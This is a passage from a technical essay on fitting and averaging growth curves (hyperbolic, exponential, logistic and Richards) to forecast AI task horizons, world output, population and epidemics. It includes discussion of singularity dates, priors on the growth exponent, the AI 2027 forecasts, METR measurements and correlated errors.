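and the negative outer exponent sends y to infinity. If growth starts at one doubling a year (g = 0.69), this singularity date is 14 years away for p = 1.1, twice as far as for the p = 1.2 in the opening table.

The exponent p also determines how doubling times change. The time to get from y to 2y is proportional to y^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If each takes 10% less time than the last, then 2^(1−p) = 0.9 and p = 1 + log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.15. The doubling times then form a geometric series whose sum is the time to the singularity.

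| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to the singularity, in multiples of the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter | 10 |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 4.2 |
| 1.55 | 32% shorter | 3.2 |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 |

"Doubling time" is ambiguous when growth accelerates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of p = 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19.0 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the current growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the singularity comes after 16.7 months.

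Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of the equation with random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He found p = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median singularity date of 2047. The fit put the chance of no singularity at about 10^−69, but that figure assumes the equation is correct, and Roodman says the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and got a singularity date of 13 November 2026, but Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, note that the population is still finite.

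*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that all superexponential growth in dy/dt = r y^p ends in a singularity, whereas other equations allow acceleration without one. With p above 1, the doubling time falls by a fixed amount each year and so reaches zero. During Hungary's hyperinflation of 1946, according to *The mechanism of double exponential growth in hyper-inflation*, the doubling time of prices shrank by a fixed percentage each day, and a doubling time that shrinks this way never reaches zero. An analyst who fits dy/dt = r y^p to a series like that would estimate a p above 1 and forecast a singularity that the true process doesn't have.

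### Adding a ceiling

The generalised Richards equation adds a ceiling K and a second shape parameter a:

dy/dt = r y^p (1 − (y/K)^a).

The larger a is, the later the slowdown begins. The absolute increase per year peaks when y/K = (p/(p + a))^(1/a).

| Settings | Resulting curve | Level at which the yearly increase peaks |
|---|---|---|
| K → ∞, p = 1 | Exponential | no peak |
| K → ∞, p > 1 | Hyperbolic | no peak |
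| p = 1, a = 1 | Logistic | 50% of the ceiling |
| p = 1, a → 0, with ra held fixed | Gompertz | 37% |
| p = 1, a → ∞ | Exponential that stops abruptly at K | 100% |
| p = 1.2, a = 1 | Accelerating at first, then levelling off | 55% |

When a is small, 1 − (y/K)^a is close to a log(K/y), so the equation is approximately the Gompertz equation, dy/dt = μ y log(K/y), where μ = ra. The proportional growth rate then falls linearly as log y increases. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023) rescales the growth rate in this way so that one equation can cover Gompertz, logistic and capped exponential growth in tumours.

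The equation still restricts the possible curves, because growth can slow only through a factor of the form 1 − (y/K)^a. Sandberg and colleagues' warning about the logistic therefore applies to this equation too.

Another equation with one extra parameter raises time to a power: log₂ y = a + bt^k. Growth is exponential when k = 1, while the growth rate rises over time if k is higher and falls if it is lower. The curve has no ceiling or singularity, but its shape depends on the starting date the analyst chooses. With k = 1.2, the growth rate rises by 15% each time the elapsed time doubles, so the same k implies a milder acceleration if the starting date is earlier.

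### What a record of 14 systems says about p

In dy/dt = r y^p, the proportional growth rate itself rises at (p − 1)g² per year. Matching this to the quadratic, whose growth rate rises by 2c doublings per year each year, gives

c = (p − 1) b² (log 2)/2,

where b is growth in doublings per year and log is the natural logarithm. The invented record of 14 systems has b = 2, so c = 1.39(p − 1), and the standard error of 0.29 for the curvature becomes one of 0.21 for p. Suppose the estimated curvature is 0.2. Then p is 1.14 ± 0.21, and the best estimate puts the singularity 3.8 years after the last system. One standard error higher, it comes within a year of the last system. One standard error lower, p is 0.93 and there is no singularity.

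The main argument for a continuous parameter is that a posterior for p shows directly that the data fit slowing, steady and fast-accelerating growth, while a list of weighted curves can give the impression that the data have selected one shape. A continuous parameter also avoids abrupt shifts in weight between curves. In the earlier example, moving one system by 0.3 doublings changed the quadratic's stacking weight from 19% to 45%. Here, raising the last system by the same amount would raise the estimate of p by 0.07, a third of its standard error. The forecast remains sensitive, however, because that small change would bring the singularity forward by more than a year and a half.

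Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need. In their random version of the equation, improvements arrive one at a time after unpredictable waits. Suppose that each improvement is a doubling and that the expected wait shrinks by 10% each time. By their approximate formula, an observer who knows the starting rate and the rate of shrinkage needs about 14 doublings to distinguish this from steady growth if the error rates are set at 5%. By then, the expected time left before growth becomes infinite is 23% of what it was at the start. They also prove that no test with a fixed number of observations can reliably detect every p above 1, since p can be arbitrarily close to 1.

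### A smooth prior or a lump at p = 1?

With data this weak, the conclusions about p depend heavily on its prior. A smooth prior gives zero probability to p being exactly 1, and no amount of data can change that. A prior with a lump at p = 1 might instead put half the probability there and spread the other half smoothly. The table compares the two priors for the estimate of 1.14 ± 0.21. The smooth part is a normal distribution centred on 1, and growth in the middle of the record is fixed at two doublings a year.

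| Standard deviation of the smooth part | Smooth prior: p above 1 | Smooth prior: singularity within five years of the last system | With lump: p exactly 1 | With lump: singularity within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.22 | 69% | 40% | 56% | 17% |
| 1 | 75% | 54% | 80% | 11% |

The middle row corresponds to the earlier prior on growth rates, which allowed one to three doublings a year. Widening the smooth prior makes an early singularity more probable. When the prior includes a lump, increasing the width from 0.22 to 1 makes an early singularity less probable, because the Jeffreys-Lindley effect shifts probability to the exponential. Adding a lump therefore brings back the discrete comparison between curves and its dependence on prior width.

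Roodman notes that growth per person in the United States has been remarkably steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year, which suggests that near-exponential growth can last. He also argues that standard growth theory produces steady growth only when the economist assumes it, so a value of p exactly equal to 1 would look like a coincidence. For a five-year forecast, it hardly matters whether p is exactly 1 or almost 1. At two doublings a year, p = 1.001 puts the singularity about 700 years away. A narrow peak around 1 on top of a broader distribution gives nearly the same forecasts as a lump of probability at exactly 1, and the forecaster doesn't have to claim that growth might be exactly exponential.

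Li and colleagues show that a smooth prior with positive density at p = 1 also makes the average wait for the singularity infinite, even among the cases in which a singularity is certain. Values of p barely above 1 imply such long waits that they dominate the average. In their illustration, the median wait is 17 months. The median wait or the probability of a singularity by a given date is therefore a better summary than the average.

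### How the parameters trade off

The value of r means little without p. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, fitted the equation to counts of new cases from the early phase of 20 outbreaks, with y as the cumulative total and dy/dt as the new cases. For Ebola in two districts of Sierra Leone, they estimated r = 2.38 and p = 0.21 in Kenema, and r = 0.08 and p = 0.97 in Bo. Although r is about 30 times larger in Kenema, the proportional growth rates at 100 cumulative cases, r × 100^(p−1), are close, at 0.063 in Kenema and 0.070 in Bo. Fitting g at a date in the middle of the record, rather than r, removes much of this trade-off between r and p.

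Adding a ceiling makes the problem worse, because a low *p* and an early slowdown both bend the curve down. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, fitted several members of the family to the same weekly Ebola counts. With *a* fixed at 1, they estimated *p* = 0.85 and a final total of 11,000 cases. When they also estimated *a*, they got *a* = 0.11, *p* = 0.96 and a total of 13,000. These data cover the whole epidemic, including its decline, and an unfinished series would constrain the parameters much less.

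Liyanage and colleagues prove that perfect data would determine every parameter, and they report that simulated noisy data did too. The second result is hard to accept because, with 20% noise on the weekly mpox counts, their interval for the final total was 30,998 to 31,002. Even a simple average of 32 such counts would be off by about 3.5%. Their full equation also had larger squared errors than its own special cases on all three datasets, which is impossible at the true best fit. The fitting procedure may have stayed close to its starting values.

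Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measure uncertainty as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between an interval's upper and lower ends, so a value of 1 means a tenfold range. In their simulations, this measure generally fell as the series grew longer and tended to rise when they estimated several parameters together. They warn that a narrow interval doesn't necessarily contain the true value.

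### Exponents and forecasts in epidemics

Viboud and colleagues found an average p of 0.61 across their 20 outbreaks. This is well below 1, the value for exponential growth, which standard epidemic theory assumes for the early phase. Each record had 6 to 20 data points, and most estimates of p were uncertain.

| Outbreak | Data points | p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.98 (0.91–1.0) |
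| Ebola, Guéckédou, Guinea, 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.71 (0.31–1.0) |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 9 weeks | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) |
| Ebola, Grand Bassa, Liberia, 2014 | 9 weeks | 0.42 (0.09–0.83) |
| Ebola, Bomi, Liberia, 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.14 (0–0.37) |

They did not allow p to exceed 1, and at least seven of the 20 intervals end exactly at 1. The intervals therefore can't show whether any of those outbreaks grew faster than exponentially. An analyst who used the same upper limit for AI data would rule out superexponential growth in advance.

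Small errors in p matter even over short periods. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96 and fitted an exponential to the first 15 days. The exponential's forecasts for the next 15 days soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks. With the same settings and no random noise, cumulative cases reach about 18,000 on day 30, while an exponential that matches the early data gives roughly twice as many.

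Forecasts from the family have had mixed results. In *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets*, a logistic curve for Ebola in Guinea placed the turning point in November 2014 and was only 2.8% too high the following June. The same study found decisive Bayes factors in favour of the Richards curve for Liberia. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* reports that the generalised logistic can underestimate new cases before the turning point.

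Forecasters who used flexible equations still had to change curves. *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic* covers an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo between March and September 2019. The forecasters began with a logistic, switched to a Richards curve after four weeks, then to a version with continuing transmission, and finally to a sum of two logistics. They switched when a curve's intervals no longer covered enough of the data. For COVID-19 in Colombia, *An investigation of spatial-temporal patterns and predictions of the coronavirus 2019 pandemic* found that a curve made of several overlapping waves fitted 90 days of cases better than the generalised logistic or Richards curve. No value of p, a or K can produce a second wave, or a new burst of AI progress after a plateau.

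### Curves without a fixed form

Gaussian processes and splines can follow almost any shape. A Gaussian process treats values at different dates as correlated, usually less strongly the further apart the dates are. A spline joins short polynomial pieces smoothly. Both are useful for filling gaps within a record, as in Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve for task difficulty.

Beyond the last system, forecasts from Gaussian processes and splines depend on settings that the data barely test. In a common type of Gaussian process with a length scale of one year, the correlation with the last system is 61% after one year and 1% after three. The forecast then returns to the average the analyst assumed. If that average is a constant, the predicted horizons fall back towards the middle of their past range. If it is a straight line on a log scale, the forecast returns to an exponential. A natural cubic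 spline continues in a straight line from its last point, while an ordinary cubic spline extends its final cubic piece, which can rise or fall sharply. An analyst who fits a spline to log horizons therefore chooses between a steady exponential and a rapidly changing growth rate by choosing a software setting. With the exponent p, readers can at least see that choice and disagree with the prior on p.

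## What happens to an average when one curve reaches infinity?

If a prior on p, or a list of candidate curves, gives any weight to a hyperbolic trend, the average forecast eventually becomes infinite. Suppose the time horizon first doubles in 4.3 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches infinity after 43 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. By then, a steady exponential that doubles every 4.3 months has grown about 1,000-fold. The table shows both curves as multiples of the starting horizon, and their mean when the hyperbolic curve has a weight of 1%.

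| Month | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Mean with 1% on the hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 48 | 216 | 50 |
| 36 | 331 | 154,000 | 1,900 |
| 42 | 872 | 56 billion | 560 million |
| 43 | 1,024 | infinite | infinite |

After three years, the 1% weight makes the mean almost six times the exponential's value. From month 43, any positive weight makes the mean infinite. Averaging logarithms doesn't help, because the logarithm of infinity is also infinite.

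Percentiles are less sensitive than the mean to a curve that reaches infinity, but a small change in that curve's weight can make them infinite too. Once the hyperbolic curve is infinite, the 90th percentile of the mixture is infinite if that curve's weight exceeds 10%, and the median is infinite if it exceeds 50%. With a weight of 9%, the 90th percentile equals the 98.9th percentile of the other curves' combined forecast, but with a weight of 11% it is infinite, and an analyst can rarely justify a weight to within two percentage points.

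The mean forecast becomes infinite sooner when p is fitted instead of choosing from a list of curves. A bell-shaped posterior for p gives some probability, however small, to a singularity on any date after the last system, so the mean is infinite from the first day of the forecast.

### Averaging dates instead of levels

Forecasters can avoid infinite levels by asking when the horizon will reach some threshold h. For a curve that only rises, the horizon has reached h by time t exactly when its level at t is at least h. Hence

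P(h reached by t) = Σₖ wₖ P(y(t) ≥ h | Mₖ),

whether the weights come from stacking or from posterior probabilities. The date forecast contains the same information as the level forecast, but a singularity no longer produces an infinite value.

Suppose an analyst gives 20% to the hyperbolic curve above, 50% to the exponential, and 30% to a logistic that starts at nearly the same rate and has a ceiling 256 times the starting level. The table shows the month in which each curve reaches each of four thresholds.

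| Increase | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 14.8 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| 128-fold | 22.4 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,024-fold | 28.0 | 43.0 | never | infinite | 43.0 |
| About a million-fold | 37.8 | 86.0 | never | infinite | 86.0 |

The hyperbolic curve now gives a finite date, but the logistic never reaches a threshold above its ceiling, which makes the mean date infinite. Dropping the logistic and averaging the other two dates gives 38.7 months for a 1,024-fold increase. That figure would stay the same if the logistic's weight rose from 30% to 90% and the other two kept the same relative weights, so it is misleading unless the analyst also reports the probability of never reaching the threshold.

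If each finite date for the 1,024-fold increase has a standard deviation of six months, the date's 10th percentile is 28 months, its median is 44.5 months and its 90th percentile is "never". Moving 15 percentage points of probability from the hyperbolic curve to the exponential delays the median by only 1.5 months. The same change makes the 90th percentile of the level at month 43 finite instead of infinite.

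Medians and threshold dates are not enough when someone needs the mean level. A planner whose losses grow in proportion to the horizon needs it, and her expected loss is still infinite no matter how the forecaster summarises the distribution.

### Limits on growth and geometric pools

A limit on the growth rate makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends mostly on the limit. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The hyperbolic curve reaches that speed after 33 months and continues as an exponential, so by month 43 it has grown about 15 million-fold. If the shortest possible doubling takes a week, it has grown about 240 billion-fold by the same month. With a 10% weight on this curve, the two limits give means of about 1.5 million and 24 billion. The analyst therefore needs independent evidence for the limit, such as how long it takes to train and test a new system. The curve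 reaches the 1,024-fold increase at 28 months under both limits, because neither has taken effect by then.

Geometric pooling multiplies the densities instead of adding them:

p(y) ∝ Πₖ p(y | Mₖ)^wₖ.

With weights of 90% on the exponential and 10% on the hyperbolic curve, and equal normal errors on the log scale, the geometric pool at month 42 is centred on 12.4 doublings, or about 5,000-fold growth. Neither curve predicts anything close to that, and the pool is no wider than either curve's own forecast. After month 43, the hyperbolic curve gives zero density to every finite level. Because a geometric pool multiplies the curves' densities, the result is zero everywhere and there is no pooled forecast. Pooling dates instead of levels has the same problem. For the date of a 1,024-fold increase, the exponential gives zero probability to "never" and the logistic gives zero probability to every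 actual date. A geometric pool gives zero probability to any outcome that is impossible under one of the curves, which makes little sense when the curves are rough approximations.

### Estimating a singularity date

The singularity date is hard to estimate from noisy data. *Think Fast* (2026) studied the time horizons of AI systems that had to answer without written reasoning. The hyperbolic fit had an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the exponential, and its singularity date was unstable when the researchers refitted it to resampled data.

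The lower R² is weak evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. A hyperbolic curve with a free exponent can match an exponential as closely as desired if its singularity is far enough away, so its best fit on the same scale should be at least as good. A lower R² suggests that the fit restricted the exponent, used a different scale or stopped before it reached the optimum.

The singularity date is unstable because the time to reach it, 1/((p − 1)g), can change by centuries with a small change in p near 1, and becomes negative when p falls below 1. Averaging such dates over resamples is meaningless. The reciprocal, (p − 1)g, is much easier to summarise because it passes smoothly through zero. An analyst can also report the share of resamples without a singularity, and the median date with those resamples counted as "never".

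### World population since 1960

The formula for world population that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 has had the longest test. They fitted it to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. In billions, it is approximately

N = 179/τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years. The typical error was only 7%. They also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the singularity date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A date that becomes more precise over a thousand years looks like strong support for a curve.

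The formula failed soon afterwards. It implies annual growth of 0.99/τ, or 1.7% in 1968 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). For 2020, the formula gives a population of 27 billion, but the actual figure was about 7.8 billion.

The error took much longer to show in the population count. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Anyone who compared only levels would have seen no problem for a quarter of a century after the growth rate peaked. Growth rates are noisier, but they reveal a change in trend earlier.

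*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failed forecast to the formula's omission of finite resources. That explanation is doubtful, since Roodman describes birth rates falling in most of the world while living standards rose. A logistic curve with a ceiling based on food supply might have forecast the slowdown for the wrong reason. *End of the world in 2026?* also reports that a hyperbolic curve with its singularity around 2100 fits the later data reasonably well, so an analyst can keep the hyperbolic form after a failed forecast by moving the date of the singularity.

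### Roodman's explosion dates

Roodman hoped that adding random shocks would make infinite world output possible but not inevitable. His model treats history as one of many paths the economy could have taken, some of which may never explode. He gives those paths an explosion date of infinity, so the median date is finite whenever more than half the paths explode.

Whether the paths explode depends on the starting point. When he fits the model to data from 1 million BCE onwards and starts from output at that time, 97.8% of paths never explode. When he starts the same fitted model from output in 2019, practically all of them do, with a median date of 2060. Using data for every tenth year after 1950, instead of annual data, brings that median forward to 2041. His preferred version, which gives the 2047 median, has a 95% interval of plus or minus 16 years.

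That interval leaves out uncertainty about the form of the equation, and recent data suggest that this uncertainty matters. With data up to 2000, the preferred version gives a median of 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moves it 16 years later, to 2047. An alternative series for early output, also ending in 2000, gives 2022, which has already passed. When Roodman compares each observation with a forecast based only on earlier ones, output is surprisingly high from 1820 to 1913 and surprisingly low since 1990. The model therefore fits the acceleration over 12,000 years better than the past few decades, which matter more for a forecast to 2047.

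Roodman himself doesn't expect infinite output. He reads the singularity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will eventually matter, and he suggests three candidates:

- Innovations take time to spread, although the equation treats their effects as instantaneous.
- People change how much they consume and invest when circumstances change.
- The flow of usable energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior limits production.

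Delays alone would still allow output to become enormous. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in his simulation exploded and then collapsed to zero, so a physical limit need not lead to a plateau. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable in either direction, and that artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause of an explosion.

Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, restates the forecast as a 50% probability that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043. This is easier to check than a date for infinite output, but it relies on the same equation.

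### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

The best-known hyperbolic curve for AI comes from the research behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assigns a 45% probability to doublings that all take the same time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic assigns 50%, 40% and 10%.

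Jurkovic and Lifland combine dates rather than levels, so an infinite horizon doesn't make their average infinite. Jurkovic's central threshold is 1.5 months of human working time and Lifland's is ten years. The table shows how many months the three curves take to reach each threshold, before any adjustment for cost, speed or AI's contribution to research.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
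|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years | 37 | 73 | 168 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 80, but the hyperbolic curve reaches them only eight months apart. Even the slowest curve has no ceiling, so the list gives no probability to a trend that levels off below the threshold. After all adjustments, Lifland and Jurkovic both had a median of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

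*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the computational physicist titotal, attacks the choice of curve. It objects that the singularity date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The critique also objects that the forecasters fixed the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, without any uncertainty, and that their "exponential" case was superexponential too, because the simulation assumed that AI would speed up research. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that a coding error had exaggerated this speed-up and shifted the median by about nine months.

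titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. One had doublings that shrank by 8.4% each time, and the other was a quadratic in the logarithm. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second one of a few months. This is a strong objection to treating a good fit as support for a singularity. It doesn't show that the quadratic is the better curve.

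In a reply, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027, conceded several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that a forecast should ideally include uncertainty about it, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also defended using judgement where data are lacking. They said that without built-in superexponential growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the probability would still be above 10%.

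The choice of curve still matters when forecasters average dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the original time-horizon method with median parameters gives January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. With Kokotajlo's settings in the newer version, switching to exponential growth delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

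The newer version keeps a superexponential trend on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic had already pointed out that METR measures whether a system completes tasks, not whether it beats a human, so a system that fails more often on longer tasks has a finite horizon even if humans do worse. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't determine when the horizon would become infinite or show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

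## How do correlated errors and the error scale change the comparison?

In the invented records so far, each AI system deviated from the trend independently of the others, by about half a doubling. In real series, neighbouring systems tend to deviate in the same direction, and the newest values are the least certain. Some analysts also measure deviations in minutes instead of doublings. Each of these differences can change which curve appears to fit best.

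### Why neighbouring systems err together

A residual is the distance between a data point and the fitted curve. Residuals are correlated partly because of how analysts choose frontier points. By default, Epoch AI and METR count a system only if it performed strictly better than every earlier release. In the invented record, the trend rises by 0.4 doublings in the ten weeks between systems. If one system lands 0.8 doublings above the trend, a system released ten weeks later counts only if it is more than 0.4 doublings above the trend. A high point is therefore followed by another high point or a gap.

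Successive systems from one developer also share training methods, so they probably share strengths too. METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all the difference comes from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which seem to suit that system. A successor with the same strength would score high for the same reason.

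Finally, all systems attempt the same tasks. If a ten-hour task is easier than its recorded time suggests, it raises the horizon of every system that can just manage it. METR computes each system's interval separately, so the intervals don't reflect these shared errors. METR (2026) pointed out in January that comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because performance is correlated. This helps less with estimating curvature, which involves comparing early systems with late ones, because their horizons depend on different tasks.

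Repeated runs by one system on the same task are even more correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if these runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* adds that runs launched together may share infrastructure, which is another reason not to count them as separate evidence.

### How much information do 14 systems carry?

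Suppose the correlation between neighbouring residuals is r and fades geometrically with distance, so that systems two places apart have a correlation of r². A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With an error correlation of r = 0.6, 14 systems provide roughly as much information as 14 × 0.4/1.6 = 3.5 independent ones. This doubles the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size.

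The formula is meant for the average of a long series, so it is only a rough guide to the curvature of a short one. In an exact calculation for 14 evenly spaced systems, correlation makes the curvature's standard error 1.34 times as large if the analyst knows the true scatter. Usually she has to estimate the scatter from the residuals, which are about 25% too small because the fitted parabola bends to follow runs of high or low points. Together, these effects make the true standard error 1.8 times the one she reports, which is close to what the formula implies.

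### Random walks that bend by chance

An exponential trend can come with two very different kinds of error. In the usual regression, the logarithm of the series is a fixed line plus independent noise:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t.

In a random walk with drift, each value starts from the previous one:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Both models have the same average growth μ. In the first, knowing that one system beat the trend doesn't help predict whether the next one will. In the second, a random walk, the gain is permanent and later growth starts from the higher level. A new training method that everyone keeps using would act like a lasting shock, whereas a lucky set of test runs would affect only one point. If several positive shocks fall late in the record, the random walk bends upwards even though μ hasn't changed.

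The table compares three kinds of error in the record of 14 systems. In each case the analyst sees a scatter of half a doubling around her parabola and assumes the errors are independent. The last column uses an estimated curvature of 0.58, a reported standard error of 0.29 and a prior standard deviation of 0.3.

| Actual errors | True standard error, as a multiple of the reported one | Chance that a straight trend appears curved by two reported standard errors | Bayes factor for the exponential, after correction |
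|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 5% | 0.51 |
| Correlation of 0.6 between neighbours | 1.8 | about 26% | 0.99 |
| Random walk with drift | 2.6 | about 44% | 1.03 |

The two-to-one evidence for curvature disappears in both lower rows. The last row is an extreme case, since it requires lasting shocks of about 0.6 doublings every ten weeks. Real AI series probably contain both lasting shocks and temporary errors.

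Treating correlated errors as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a long record. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) fits a scaling law to yearly records from many cities. Over 51 years, the standard error that assumes independent noise is too small by a factor of 6.4. A random-walk calculation matches the observed uncertainty to within 10% for periods of 35 years or more.

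An analyst could try to estimate r along with the curve, but 14 systems are too few. An estimate of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.2, and fitting the trend first would bias the estimate downwards. She needs evidence about the errors from other series.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pooled such evidence from the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. Most series were short, often 15 or 20 years. At each possible date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

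They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If the trend comes from m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and the factor in front accounts for error in the estimated size of the shocks. With m = 5, the expected squared error is 2.4 after one year, 20 after five years and 200 after 20 years.

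The actual errors grew with τ at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}.

With θ = 0.63, which gives successive yearly changes a correlation of 0.45, the predicted forecast errors matched the observed ones well across nearly all 20 horizons. That θ was chosen to fit those same errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. The match in how the errors grew with the horizon is better evidence, because one parameter had to fit every horizon. Averaging direct estimates from the individual series gave a θ of only 0.25. The test also excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

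Allowing for correlated errors, Farmer and Lafond calculated a 5% chance that the price of solar modules would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correlation (θ = 0), their formula gives about 1%.

Adding a second curve may not make a forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. Their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so averaging the two forecasts would cancel little of the error.

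Random-walk errors also weaken the earlier conclusion that the choice of curve dominates a long forecast. With the shocks in the table's last row, the exponential's five-year forecast has a standard deviation of about 5.2 doublings, compared with 1.3 under independent noise. If the other curves have errors of the same size, differences between the curves account for 59% of the five-year variance instead of 96%.

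### Minutes or doublings?

The scale on which an analyst measures errors can determine which curve fits better. Suppose a series has the values 1, 8, 180 and 1,000 minutes in years 1 to 4. The candidates are an exponential and a power of time (y = At^k), each with two parameters. The table shows each curve's best fit when the analyst minimises squared error in doublings or in minutes.

| Curve and error scale | Year 1 (actual: 1) | Year 2 (actual: 8) | Year 3 (actual: 180) | Year 4 (actual: 1,000) | Total squared error |
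|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doublings | 1.0 | 11 | 114 | 1,237 | 0.69 |
| Power of time, doublings | 0.6 | 21 | 160 | 681 | 2.7 |
| Exponential, minutes | 5.1 | 30 | 172 | 1,001 | 546 |
| Power of time, minutes | 0.2 | 16 | 178 | 1,000 | 63 |

The exponential is the clear winner on the log scale, but the power of time is on the raw scale. On the raw scale, missing the last value by 1% adds 100 to the squared error, while overestimating the first value tenfold adds only 81. The two largest values therefore determine almost all of the raw-scale fit. The error scale also changes the exponential's own forecast for year 6, which is 145,000 minutes when fitted on the log scale and 34,000 when fitted on the raw scale.

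Log errors make more sense when measurements are typically wrong by some factor, as time horizons are. A raw-scale fit with equal weights assumes that a one-minute horizon and a 1,000-minute horizon have errors of the same size in minutes. Squared errors can't be compared across scales. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic, fitted to raw horizons, and 340 for METR's exponential, fitted to logarithms. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. To compare the models properly, an analyst can convert a density for log y into a density for y by dividing it by y.

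### Uneven errors at the frontier

Errors still differ in size on a log scale. METR's intervals have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained to set an upper bound. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

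Weighted regression divides each squared residual by that point's error variance. If we assume normally distributed errors on a log scale, the intervals give a standard error of about 0.5 doublings for a typical system and 0.95 for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 gets less than a third of the usual weight. This reduces the last point's large influence on curvature. In the invented record, measuring the last system one doubling too high raises the estimated curvature by 0.24 at the usual weight and by 0.11 at the reduced weight.

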